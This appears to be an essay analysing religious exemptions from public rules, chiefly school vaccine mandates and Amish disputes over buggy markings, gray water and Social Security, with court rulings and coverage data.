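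Caps work badly for separate communities. An Amish school with 30 pupils could have only one unvaccinated child, which is hardly different from having no exemption. Setting the cap by district would give such a school more freedom, but would also let all the district's unvaccinated children attend the same school.

### Ending nonmedical exemptions

Repealing nonmedical exemptions treats all objectors alike, and officials no longer have to assess anyone's beliefs. Repeal also has the best evidence of raising vaccination coverage, though its effect on medical exemptions depends on how carefully legislators write the law.

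California's repeal of nonmedical vaccine exemptions, Senate Bill 277, took effect in 2016. Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019), in *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, compared California with a weighted average of other states that matched its figures before the repeal. Relative to that average, measles vaccination among kindergartners rose by 3.3 percentage points and nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 points. Medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points from a base of 0.2 percent, so on these figures they replaced about a sixth of the nonmedical ones.

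The county results are less encouraging. Nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 points and medical ones rose by 2.4, offsetting about three-fifths of the drop. The two estimates use different data and comparison states, and small counties probably count for more in the county estimate. Overall vaccine coverage still rose by 4.3 points, and it rose most in the counties where it had been lowest.

Few of those new medical exemptions can have been due to new illness. California's law let doctors exempt children for reasons that don't make a vaccine unsafe for the child, such as family medical history. Legislators tightened the law in 2019.

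#### New York's repeal in 2019

New York had exempted children since 1966 if their parents held "genuine and sincere religious beliefs" against vaccination. According to legislators cited by the Second Circuit, the share of pupils using this exemption in private and parochial schools rose from 0.54 percent to 1.53 percent shortly before the state repealed it. In six schools in Rockland County, at the centre of the 2018–19 measles outbreak, the share was as high as 20 percent. City health officials traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. Twenty-six of the 44 were pupils with religious exemptions, so the other 18 apparently had none.

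New York's legislature ended the religious exemption on 13 June 2019, by 84 votes to 61 in the Assembly and 36 to 26 in the Senate. The law took effect immediately. Unlike California, Maine and Connecticut, New York did not let children keep exemptions they already had.

In *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*, Correira, Kamstra and colleagues (2024) followed 3,632 schools outside New York City. The share of private and parochial pupils with all their required vaccines rose from 88.4 percent in 2018–19 to 94.1 percent a year later and 95.2 percent by 2021–22. In public schools it rose from 97.6 to 98.4 percent. Medical exemptions fell slightly, which Correira and colleagues suggest was because New York soon defined them more strictly and required better documentation.

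These averages give large schools more weight. With every private or parochial school weighted equally, average coverage in 2021–22 was only 89.9 percent, so many small schools still had low coverage. Correira and colleagues also found that 4.1 percent of private and parochial pupils outside the city had some exemption before the repeal. This is well above the legislators' 1.53 percent, possibly because the two figures cover different schools.

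#### West Virginia and Florida

Two states have been moving the other way. In one of them, West Virginia, Governor Patrick Morrisey issued an executive order to allow religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements, but the order was on hold in July 2026 (Fields, *West Virginia school vaccine requirements remain in effect as legal challenge continues*, 2026). In October the state's highest court combined two cases on the question (Douglas, *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court*, 2026). It also agreed to let the governor take part and wanted to hear oral arguments, while the vaccine law stayed in force (News and Sentinel, *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal*, 2026).

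Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, wants to end all school vaccine mandates. Republicans in the state House blocked a repeal in the spring (Techdirt, 2026, *FL House GOP Roadblocks DeSantis’ Childhood Vaccine Requirements Repeal*). In August the health department proposed a narrower rule that would drop the requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib and pneumococcal vaccines (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The measles requirement would stay, but the rule would extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs and let parents keep their children out of the state vaccine database (CBS News, *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*). A legal petition stalled the rule in October (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

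The database change could do more damage than its size suggests, because it would remove information that the looser terms depend on. Officials who don't know where exempt children are can't exclude them during an outbreak or notice a cluster forming.

In both states the executive tried to change the terms without new legislation. Michigan's health officials did the same in 2015, but in the opposite direction, and the president of a group that opposes mandates called it "a stealth move". New York's repeal was at least as unwelcome to the people it affected, but elected legislators debated it and voted in public. That probably makes the repeal harder for opponents to dismiss, though they have still challenged it in court. Litigation continues elsewhere too. On 3 December 2026 the US Supreme Court refused a Maine father's request for an exemption for his son, according to *Supreme Court rules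 against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026).

### Testing sincerity

Nothing in New York's figures suggests that testing sincerity held down the number of religious exemptions. The state's old law required a check that objectors really held their beliefs, which seems a natural test if exemptions should go to the people whom compulsion would burden most. Religious exemptions nearly tripled anyway, and they outnumbered medical ones five to one. Some of the growth may have come from newly sincere objectors.

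An official reading a parent's letter can judge only the letter, so a parent who writes well, or copies from someone who does, has an advantage over a devout parent who doesn't. Checking the letter against church teaching doesn't help much. Amish doctrine does not forbid vaccination, yet the Amish parents in *Miller* say their faith does not permit it, and the court accepted for the purposes of the case that they were sincere.

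A religious test also turns away a parent with an equally deep secular objection. Florida's proposal to accept "moral and ethical beliefs" would remove that unfairness, but those beliefs are even harder to check. Some states have stopped checking. Wyoming's supreme court ruled in 2001 that the state's health department had no authority to examine the sincerity of a parent's religious objection.

Even a perfect test of sincerity would not measure the danger to other people. It would exempt nearly every family at a religious school where most parents sincerely object to vaccination. It would also reject a half-hearted objector whose child would be the only unvaccinated pupil in a school of 500, though that one exemption would add far less risk. Sincerity can help officials decide who should get a limited number of exemptions, but not how many are safe.

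### Signs that the terms are wrong

Rapid growth in exemptions suggests that the terms are too loose. Nationally, the share of kindergartners with vaccine exemptions rose from 2.5 percent in 2018–19 to 3.6 percent in 2024–25, almost entirely for nonmedical reasons, according to *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage*. Clusters of unvaccinated children are a more urgent warning sign. In some Michigan schools, only 30 to 40 percent of pupils are vaccinated, and the state's chief medical officer says it is impossible to keep measles out of those schools.

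A jump in medical exemptions can mean that the terms are too strict, because parents who can't get any other exemption look for a doctor willing to grant a medical one. *Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations* calls these exemptions a pressure point in Australia for this reason. New York's experience suggests that a tighter definition of medical exemptions can prevent this without bringing back nonmedical ones.

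Families may also leave childcare or school. Some of the non-vaccinating parents interviewed in New South Wales talked about withdrawing their children from childcare, working less or homeschooling. But *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no rise in homeschooling linked to California's repeal of these exemptions. The results may differ because parents can arrange informal childcare with friends more easily than they can teach a child for years.

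Others stay and break the rule. New York fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The parents will neither vaccinate nor homeschool, because they believe that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development, and they say further fines would close the schools. The fines so far have been lenient. The law allows up to $2,000 per pupil per day, and the largest fine, $52,000, covered only one day for each of 26 pupils. Over a 180-day school year, after the 14-day grace period, the maximum for those 26 would be more than $8 million, which no small Amish school could pay. If the state doesn't collect the money and the parents don't give way, the same unvaccinated children will stay in the same classrooms, and the stricter law won't have made their neighbours any safer.

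## What courts ask before they grant an exemption

The three Amish schools that New York fined took the state to court. They argue that its vaccination law violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to prohibit the free exercise of religion. If they win, judges will be able to order exemptions that legislators have refused to grant.

### How a judge decides

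A judge first checks that the objectors sincerely hold their belief. The belief doesn't have to be true, or even common in their own church. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who studies vaccine policy, says no one doubts the sincerity of the Amish families in this case, according to 930 AM The Answer's *Parents can opt their children out of LGBTQ-friendly storybooks*.

The judge then considers how heavily the law burdens the belief. Fining parents for following their religion is a burden, and so is making them choose between their religion and their child's schooling.

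Next, the judge asks whether the law is neutral and generally applicable. It isn't neutral if legislators acted out of hostility to religion. It isn't generally applicable if officials can excuse people for whatever reasons they find persuasive. It also fails that test if it permits comparable secular conduct, meaning conduct that undermines the law's purpose at least as much as the religious conduct it restricts.

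If a park bans open flames for everyone during a dry summer, a congregation that wants a candlelit service has to obey the ban. The congregation has a much better case for an exemption if the rangers allow barbecues, which are at least as likely to start a fire.

Courts usually apply *rational-basis review* to a neutral and generally applicable law. The state needs only a legitimate aim and a law that could reasonably help to achieve it, even if the law leaves gaps. The park could defend its ban by pointing out that flames start fires. If a law is not neutral or not generally applicable, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, and the state must show that it is pursuing an interest of the highest order and couldn't achieve its aim in a way that burdens religion less. The park would then have to explain why candles in glass jars, with a ranger standing by, would not be safe enough.

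### From smallpox to storybooks

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge. Jacobson said an earlier vaccination had made him ill. The justices held that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. Later judges treated the decision as a limit on religious freedom, although it was not a ruling on that freedom, since the First Amendment's protection of religion did not bind the states until 1940. In 1922 the Court allowed schools to require vaccination even when there was no outbreak.

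The Amish won their great victory in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping theirs at home after eighth grade. The fathers believed high school would draw the children away from their faith. The Supreme Court ruled for them. (Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had not heard from most of the children.)

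In *Yoder*, Wisconsin had very little evidence that the refusal hurt anyone else. It argued that children who later left the Amish might be unable to support themselves, but it offered no figures on how many left, and the justices called the worry speculative. The trial record showed no known crimes, public assistance or unemployment among the county's Amish. As Rothschild notes in *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal*, the Court stressed that nobody had shown harm to the children's health or to public safety. *Yoder* therefore gives weak support to a refusal that endangers other people.

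*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) made exemptions much harder to win. Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two men who lost their jobs after taking peyote, an illegal drug, at a Native American Church ceremony. The Court held that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a neutral and generally applicable law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the opposite rule would let people seek exemptions from almost every civic duty, including compulsory vaccination.

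During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Court made *Smith* easier to avoid. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a case about limits on religious gatherings at home, it held that a single comparable secular exception triggers strict scrutiny. Judges are supposed to compare the risks the activities create, not people's reasons for doing them.

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) gave religious objectors another argument for an exemption. A Maryland school district had refused to let parents withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Court ruled 6–3 for the parents, holding that a law that substantially interferes with a child's religious development gets strict scrutiny even if it is neutral and generally applicable. Objectors who succeed with this argument don't have to identify a comparable secular exception, which most religious challenges to vaccine mandates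 had failed to do.

### The Amish schools' case

New York's health department audited the three schools in late 2021 and found pupils attending without proof of vaccination. It fined Dygert Road School $52,000, Twin Mountain School $46,000 and Shady Lane School $20,000. Shady Lane supplied no pupil records, so officials assumed it had one unvaccinated pupil who attended for ten days.

The schools, two Amish fathers and a representative of the state's Amish schools sued in June 2023. A federal judge dismissed *Miller v. McDonald* without a trial, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the dismissal in March 2025. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, threw out that ruling and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud*. Rothschild points out that the justices had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate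 without religious exemptions. On 30 June 2026 the appeals court ruled for New York again.

The schools conceded that the law passes rational-basis review, since vaccination reduces disease. They therefore needed the judges to apply strict scrutiny, and argued that several legislators had made remarks hostile to religion. The judges replied that a few members don't speak for a whole legislature, and that other members had spoken respectfully of religious freedom during the debate.

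The schools also argued that officials had too much discretion over medical exemptions. They alleged that half the pupils at one school had an exemption, while another school in the same community had none. The judges answered that this difference didn't prove anything without information about the pupils' health. New York's rules also require doctors to base their decisions on recognised medical standards.

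In their best-known argument, their lawyers said that in New York a child may be excused if a vaccine would harm the lungs, but "if it would harm your soul, you may not." The appeals court replied that medical exemptions serve the law's purpose because they protect the health of children whom a vaccine would injure, while religious exemptions only add to the risk of disease.

This reply isn't fully convincing, because an unvaccinated child with an allergy can spread measles as easily as an unvaccinated Amish child, and under *Tandon* judges are supposed to compare risks rather than reasons. New York has a better argument based on numbers.

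### One child's risk, or everyone's

Suppose a state has 1,000 schools with 500 pupils each, and one pupil in every school has a medical exemption. Another 5,000 pupils would claim a religious exemption if they could, which matches the five-to-one ratio New York had before its repeal. Three small Amish schools have 75 of these religious objectors and no vaccinated pupils. Whether the medical exemption is "comparable" depends on what the judge counts:

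| What the judge compares | Medical | Religious |
|---|---|---|
| One child with one child | 1 | 1 |
| All medical exemptions with the three Amish schools | 1,000 | 75 |
| All medical exemptions with all religious ones | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unvaccinated share of the child's own school | 0.2% | 100% |

The Amish schools argued that the danger from a "tiny" population in remote places "pales in comparison" to that from all the medically exempt children in the state. The Second Circuit instead considered the combined risk from each type of exemption. It reasoned that in *Tandon* the Supreme Court had compared whole categories of gatherings, not one gathering with another.

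Counting the groups together is fairer to the neighbours, because if each small group could compare itself with every medical exemption in the state, each would look harmless and a court would have to excuse them all. In the imaginary town, 25 schools with 200 refusers each would add up to 5,000 refusers.

The appeals court also considered clustering, the concentration of refusers in the same places, which had worried New York's legislators most. In 2013 and 2014, at least 285 of the state's schools had immunisation rates below 85 percent, including 170 below 70 percent. An Amish school where nearly every pupil is unvaccinated is an extreme case of clustering. The judges cited outbreaks of several diseases in Amish communities in New York and elsewhere, and concluded that isolation had not protected them.

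That conclusion about the danger to the Amish is correct, but it doesn't show how much danger they create for anyone else. The judges listed tetanus as one of the diseases that were spreading, but people catch it from contaminated wounds, not from each other. In the 2014 Ohio outbreak, only about 1 percent of the patients were outsiders. Isolation made no difference to the ruling because the judges defined New York's aim as protecting the health of everyone in the state, including Amish children. If they had defined it as protecting people who did not choose to refuse, they would still have had to count those children, but they would also have needed evidence that disease spread beyond the Amish.

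Rothschild's general concern is that judges can define the state's interest broadly or narrowly to reach the result they prefer.

#### The schools' best replies

No judge has held a trial on how separate these three schools are. The appeals court accepted the facts in the schools' complaint and still dismissed it, relying partly on legislative and administrative records. At a trial, the schools could have brought evidence about whom their pupils meet. The more contact with outsiders the evidence showed, the stronger New York's case would have been.

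They also alleged that 66,000 unvaccinated pupils attend New York schools without an exemption, and that the law doesn't cover teachers and maintenance staff. The judges called these claims speculative. But if the figure is roughly right, the state could reduce the risk far more by vaccinating those pupils than by pursuing three country schools.

Citing *Mahmoud*, the schools argued that a vaccination is a heavier burden than a storybook because it can't be undone, whereas parents can answer a storybook at home. The appeals court said the comparison depends on the type of burden, not its weight. A heavy fine, for example, isn't imprisonment even if it hurts more than a short jail term. New York's law doesn't control what children learn or make them profess a belief.

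The schools' stronger point may be that the fines could close them. Because the parents want group schooling for religious reasons, closing an Amish school would directly affect religious upbringing. New York can reply that if the parents vaccinated their children, they could keep the schools open and teach whatever they like there.

Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, it could still deny the schools an exemption. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) reports that Hiram Sasser, a lawyer for the schools, points out that 45 states allow religious exemptions, which suggests New York could manage with a milder rule. It also quotes Cory Anderson, an Amish researcher at Penn State, who favors education over a top-down approach and has praised the cooperation in Ohio. New York could answer that Ohio's vaccination drive began only after measles had arrived, and that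 excluding pupils during an outbreak also starts too late.

### A pupil who stayed at home

*Perry v. Marteney* involves much less danger to other people. Krystle and Anthony Perry enrolled their daughter in West Virginia's online public school. After about 16 months, officials learned that she lacked some of the required vaccines and removed her. The Perrys object to vaccines for religious reasons, partly because they believe many were developed using cells from aborted fetuses. They could legally teach her at home without vaccinating her, but Krystle is the family's only earner and works outside the home, and Anthony is severely disabled.

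A trial judge ordered the school to take the girl back while the case continued. On 8 April 2026 the regional federal appeals court reversed that order two to one. Wilkinson (2026), writing for the majority in *Perry v. Marteney*, held that West Virginia's law is generally applicable even though it exempts children who learn at home, in small groups of families called learning pods, or in private "microschools". The Perrys object to vaccines for religious reasons but did not choose an online school for religious reasons, so in the majority's view the state was only favoring one secular choice over another.

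Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting, thought the girl was easily comparable to the children whom the law exempts, because she also studied at home and met other children about as rarely. He would have applied strict scrutiny, and thought that exempting online pupils with religious objections would serve the state's purpose well enough, since the state could still enforce the rule in physical classrooms.

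On the facts, Niemeyer has the stronger argument. Wilkinson notes that online pupils come in for periodic tests and can join school activities, but the state could require vaccination for those visits or test the girl in a separate room. The state also permits learning pods, which put unvaccinated children in the same room every week.

Wilkinson's strongest argument is that estimating risk is mainly a job for legislators, and that judges who remove one small piece of a vaccination law at a time will eventually destroy it. This is a good reason for judges to be cautious about exemptions in crowded schools. It is less persuasive for a child who studies at home, because a court could exempt every pupil like her without adding any unvaccinated children to a classroom.

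In September, the Perrys asked the Supreme Court to take their case. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on their behalf, gives the example of a police department that lets arson investigators take a day off for secular reasons but makes homicide detectives work on their Sabbath. Under Wilkinson's rule, a detective would have no claim unless the choice of homicide over arson had itself been religious. The petition cites two other federal appeals courts that have rejected such a rule, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements.

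### What the Supreme Court has left open

The Amish schools have also asked the Supreme Court to hear their case again. Curtis gives 2 November as the date by which the justices had to decide, but no report of a decision had appeared by 5 December. 2 November may instead have been New York's deadline to reply, which the Court often extends.

The justices have meanwhile refused two parents' requests for immediate help. On 8 September they turned down a Catholic mother in New York whose son was due to start kindergarten (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*). On 3 December they turned down James Childs, the father in Maine, whose son was about to start eighth grade. Childs accepts that Maine may require vaccination but argues that if it excuses some children on medical grounds, it must excuse his son too. Totenberg reported for NPR that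 he is paying for remote lessons.

Neither refusal settles the law. The order in the Childs case was brief and unsigned, and his lawsuit continues, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026). Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted his request. The Court needs four votes to hear a case, as The Washington Times (2025) notes, but some justices may want to hear full arguments before ordering anything. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave roughly that reason in 2021 for refusing emergency relief to Maine health workers who objected to COVID-19 vaccination. As of December 2026, it seems that states can still refuse religious exemptions and that at least some justices are interested in changing this.

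### When an exemption harms other people

Judges and legislators may also go wrong by granting exemptions too freely. The law professors Micah Schwartzman, Nelson Tebbe and Richard Schragger argue in *The Costs of Conscience* (2018) that the First Amendment limits exemptions as well as protecting them, because it also forbids the government to establish a religion. In their view, the government violates that ban when an exemption for believers seriously burdens people who don't share the belief, because those people then have to support someone else's religion. One precedent for this view is a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that gave workers an absolute right to take their Sabbath off, however much this burdened employers and colleagues.

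Taken strictly, this view could put some existing vaccine exemptions in doubt. Mississippi's supreme court reached a similar result in *Brown v. Stone* (1979), though on equal protection grounds. It struck down the state's religious exemption because the law required most children to be vaccinated but exposed them to unvaccinated classmates.

Douglas Laycock, a law professor who has defended religious exemptions for decades, doesn't think harm to others should automatically rule out an exemption. When the government excuses a pacifist from the draft, somebody else has to fight, yet few people think this establishes the pacifist's religion. On this view, the government is only lifting a burden it imposed itself. Laycock would consider the harm under strict scrutiny, which lets the state refuse an exemption if it proves its interest is strong enough. He thinks the interest in vaccination usually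 is, and argued in 2021 that governments could refuse religious exemptions from COVID-19 mandates.

Both sides would therefore probably let New York enforce its law against a school full of unvaccinated children. They disagree more about exemptions that a legislature chooses to grant. Laycock would normally let the legislature accept some risk to bystanders for the sake of conscience, while Schwartzman, Tebbe and Schragger would let the bystanders challenge the exemption in court.

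Part of their disagreement is the baseline problem again. Compared with a world without the vaccination law, an exemption takes nothing from an infant in a nursery, but compared with a world where everyone obeys the law, it takes away protection the infant would have had. The second baseline makes more sense once families rely on the law, as parents do when they send a baby to a nursery because they assume the other children are immune. Small burdens on others still shouldn't be enough to defeat an exemption, since almost any accommodation inconveniences somebody.

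### The European approach

In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result by different reasoning. Czech officials had fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for refusing to have his two children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. Nursery schools had turned away the other applicants' unvaccinated children. The court ruled for the Czech Republic by 16 votes to one.

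The court decided the case under the right to respect for private life. It rejected the claims based on freedom of conscience because the applicants had not shown that their views on vaccination formed a serious and coherent enough conviction. An American judge would have been more likely to accept that the belief was sincere and move on to the next question.

The European judges asked whether the interference was proportionate to its purpose, rather than choosing between an easy test and a hard one, and gave national governments wide discretion in judging this. They reasoned that people for whom vaccination carries little risk can reasonably be asked to accept it to protect the few who can't be vaccinated. They also allowed compulsory tetanus vaccination, which protects only the person who receives it. The one dissenter, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, wanted the court to weigh each disease separately,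 which would have shown that the argument about protecting others doesn't apply to tetanus.

The size of the penalty was part of the European test. Officials could fine Vavřička only once, nobody could vaccinate his children by force, and exclusion applied to nursery school but not to primary school. The Czech constitutional court had also left room for a rare exemption on grounds of conscience. In *Miller*, the possibility of millions of dollars in further fines did not affect which test the judges applied. A European judge would have had to ask whether fines large enough to close a school were disproportionate to the danger. Under the Czech rules, the Amish parents would have paid a modest fine and sent their children to school at six.

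## Finding another duty that meets the same purpose

New York requires Amish parents to vaccinate their children or pay fines, and neither side has given way. Some older disputes over Amish refusal ended better because somebody found a substitute duty that the Amish could accept and that gave their neighbours what they needed.

Officials first need to identify the rule's purpose, which is usually narrower than its wording. Then they need to find out which feature of the rule the refusers object to, and the quickest way is to ask them. The two sides can look for an alternative that serves the purpose without that feature, test it, and revise it if it fails. Much the same process produced the Amish black-box phone, which makes calls but can't send texts.

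### The orange triangle

Many American states require slow vehicles to display a fluorescent orange triangle with a red border so that drivers approaching from behind notice them in time. The Swartzentruber Amish, one of the most conservative Amish groups, and some other Amish refuse to put it on their buggies.

A Minnesota law passed in May 1987 let buggy drivers with a permit substitute a dull black triangle with a white border for the orange one (Minnesota Legislature, 1987). Drivers who did so also had to put red reflective tape on the buggy and carry an orange triangle to display at night or in bad weather.

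Some of the Amish in Fillmore County were willing to comply, but in 1988 police ticketed fourteen who were not, and at least one went to jail. Kelley (1989), writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *State v. Hershberger*, reported that they thought the required colours too "loud" and the triangle a "worldly symbol". The legislature's substitute had changed the triangle's colour but kept its shape, added tape in another loud colour, and still required the orange emblem after dark. It was also little use to motorists, because a black triangle gave them no more warning than a black buggy already did.

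The fourteen proposed outlining their buggies in silver reflective tape and hanging lit red lanterns. Testimony suggested that the tape was at least as bright as the tape on the state's triangular emblem, and the state had no figures comparing crashes with and without the emblem. The court accepted the proposal, but the US Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Smith*. Popovich (1990), in *State v. Hershberger*, then reached the same result under Minnesota's constitution, which protects conscience more strongly than the federal one. The state had to show that the alternative would not keep the public safe, and it failed to do so. Popovich warned that such claims may seldom succeed against safety laws, but Geske (1996), in *State v. Emanuel D. Miller*, upheld a similar ruling for eight Amish defendants in Wisconsin.

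Nine Swartzentruber men in Kentucky lost their court cases over the triangle and refused to pay their fines, even though the fines were only $20 or $25 plus court costs. About ten men went to jail in early 2012 for 3 to 13 days, with each day cancelling about $50 of what they owed, according to Amish America's *Kentucky Amish Jailed*. Within weeks the legislature changed the law to allow a substitute, according to the ACLU's *Kentucky Supreme Court Upholds Convictions in Amish Buggy Dispute*.

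Kentucky's new rule, as given in FindLaw's *Slow-moving vehicle emblem or reflective tape required*, requires at least 100 square inches of white or silver tape outlining the rear of the buggy, 36 square inches on each side, and 24 square inches near the top of the left front. The Amish had begun using the new markings before the law changed, according to Amish America's *SMV Law Changed for Kentucky Amish*.

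That October the state's supreme court still upheld the old convictions. Noble (2012) held in *Gingerich v. Commonwealth* that Kentucky needed only a rational reason for its rule. Noble also pointed out that grey tape warns drivers only at night, and police had stopped these men in daylight.

### Ohio's flashing light

Ohio had let the Swartzentrubers use reflective tape and kerosene lanterns since the 1960s, according to WYSO's *‘Going with God,’ conservative Amish sue Ohio over lights law* (2025). In 2022 legislators ended that arrangement, by 85 votes to 6 in the House and 31 to 0 in the Senate. A buggy on a public road must now display, day and night, a flashing yellow light that drivers can see from 1,000 feet, according to Volzer's *H.B. 30 Final Analysis* (2022). The reflective tape has to be visible from only 500 feet, and only in headlights.

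The extra distance matters because a driver's warning time is the distance divided by the difference in speed. For a car travelling at 55 miles an hour:

| Speed of the vehicle ahead | Warning from 500 feet | Warning from 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 34 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 25 mph | 11 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 5 mph (a buggy) | 7 seconds | 14 seconds |

A state study counted 723 buggy crashes in Ohio between 2009 and 2019, according to Richland Source's *New law requires flashing lights on Amish buggies at all times* (2022). About 350 of the crashes caused injuries, and 17 people died. Of the 120 crashes in 2020, 60 percent happened during the day, when tape and lanterns do little to make buggies visible.

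But the law offered no alternative to an electric light, and the objectors were opposed to the electric light itself. One of them, Emery Troyer, feared he would come to trust the light more than God. Police had issued more than 220 tickets by early 2025, nearly all of them to Swartzentrubers. Richland Source's *Judge orders certificates of judgement against 7 Amish* (2023) describes seven men who refused to pay fines of mostly $50 and also turned down work service. The judge, John Good, had no power to jail them, so he issued judgments that would probably become liens on their land, but neither the tickets nor the judgments made buggies easier to see.

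Four Amish men sued over Ohio's flashing light law, and in November 2024 a county judge temporarily blocked its enforcement. The order was to stay in force until the court's final decision, according to *Legal Proceedings Continue in Amish Lawsuit Challenging Ohio Flashing Light Law* (bclark, 2025).

Legislators could have looked at what other Swartzentrubers already accept. Amish America's *Amish Are Suing Over The Ohio Buggy Light Law* shows buggies in Ethridge, Tennessee, with plastic pipes on their wheels. The pipes seem to flash as the wheels turn, need no electricity, and should be visible by day. The state could test on a closed road whether drivers notice them as early as they notice a lamp.

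The evidence for the lights isn't strong either. Ohio's lawyers say most drivers ease off the throttle when they see flashing yellow, and Wayne Wengerd, who represents Amish communities in dealings with the state, says most of Ohio's Amish used the lights before the law required them. Steven Burnett, a lawyer for the objectors, says there is little evidence that the lights substantially improve safety. Comparing crash rates would help, but it would take years. Suppose buggies with lights have 5 crashes per 1,000 each year, and 1,000 buggies without them have 8 crashes in one year. Because crash counts vary by chance, the true rate for the unlit buggies could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16, so the lights might make no difference. If the unlit buggies had 40 crashes over five years, the range would narrow to between 5.7 and 10.9 a year, and the lights would start to look useful.

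Anderson (2014), in *Horse and Buggy Crash Study II*, found that the triangle attracts attention well but is worse at showing drivers what is ahead and how soon they will reach it. It may also mislead overtaking drivers by drawing their eyes to the middle of the buggy and away from its edges. About 65 percent of Ohio's buggy crashes happened while a vehicle was passing. An outline of tape shows the buggy's width, so it may help passing drivers more than the triangle does, at least after dark.

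### Who is in danger on the road

Crashes between buggies and motor vehicles mostly hurt the people in the buggy. A truck that hit a buggy near Detroit Lakes, Minnesota, in October 2026 injured a young couple and two small children, but the truck's driver was unhurt, according to Y94's *Multiple people injured after truck collides with horse drawn buggy* (2026). Buggy riders would avoid most of their risk if cars stayed off the road, a much larger share than motorists would avoid if buggies did.

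So a rule about marking buggies mainly protects the refusers, and a penalty that would be reasonable for endangering strangers may be too harsh for leaving a buggy unmarked. The refusers still have some obligation to follow the rule, because children ride in buggies without having chosen to, a motorist who swerves may hit somebody else, and no one wants to have killed a family. An anonymous Swartzentruber whose buggy had been hit twice wrote in support of Ohio's law: "I never want to be hit again. And you never want to hit someone."

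Better markings also can't prevent every crash. In Michigan in 2026, a driver who had reportedly fallen asleep killed an Amish woman and her horse, according to CBS News' *Amish woman, her horse, killed after buggy struck by vehicle* (2026).

### Mulch basins in Fillmore County

Fillmore County was soon in another dispute with the Amish, over "gray water", the wastewater from baths, laundry and dishwashing but not toilets. In 2013 the county began requiring modern septic systems to keep this water from polluting the ground. Swartzentruber Amish families had always let their gray water run onto the land, and they said their religion forbade them to use septic systems. They offered to build mulch basins instead, which filter the water through pits of wood chips and are allowed in some other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with Amish* (2023).

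Four men sued in 2017, lost in 2019 and lost again on appeal, as Amish America's *Minnesota Amish Lose Appeal In “Gray Water” Case* reports. In 2021 the US Supreme Court told the Minnesota courts to reconsider. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the state let campers, hunters and owners of rustic cabins pour gray water on the ground. He wrote that the government had to prove mulch basins would fail.

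The families lost again in the trial court, but in July 2023 the state's Court of Appeals ruled for them in *Mast v. Fillmore County*. Judge Bratvold applied a federal law that subjects land-use rules to strict scrutiny, and found that the government had not justified enforcing its rule against these particular families. The trial judge had relied on speculation about what Amish gray water contains, how much of it there is and how many households object, according to Religion Clause's *County Did Not Show Compelling Interest* (2023). According to KARE 11's *Explained*, the county could no longer threaten the families with the loss of their homes.

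The ruling did not establish that mulch basins protect groundwater. Wood chips can trap grease and food scraps while microbes break them down, and other states' rules suggest that basins work in some places. The government argued that the basins would be ineffective. Conditions in Fillmore County are difficult. The county lies on cracked limestone, so dirty water can reach wells with little filtering, and its winters freeze the soil and slow the microbes.

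Both sides would have learned more from a year of sampling the water beneath a few basins, and beneath some septic systems for comparison, than they did from six years of litigation. Making the government prove that a substitute fails is hard on people who drink from nearby wells, who bear the risk until there is evidence. It would be fairer to let the families build the basins right away, have the state pay for the sampling, and require a new design if bacteria got through.

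### The Social Security bargain

In 1955 Congress brought self-employed farmers into Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits out of a tax on earnings. Many Amish regarded the programme as insurance and believed a church should look after its own old and sick members. During the spring ploughing in 1961, tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay. The public outcry helped the Amish win an exemption in 1965.

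To qualify for the exemption, applicants must object on religious grounds to both private and public insurance, and must give up all Social Security and Medicare benefits. Their sect must have existed since the end of 1950, which prevents people from founding a church to avoid the tax. It must also have a long record of supporting its dependent members. These conditions serve the programme's purpose because old people still have someone to support them and taxpayers don't have to pay for it.

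At current rates, a self-employed farmer who earns $40,000 pays about $5,650 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. An exempt farmer keeps that money, but the government will never owe him a pension or pay his hospital bills. The government loses the revenue decades before it saves on benefits, so the exemption would be harder to afford if a large share of workers used it.

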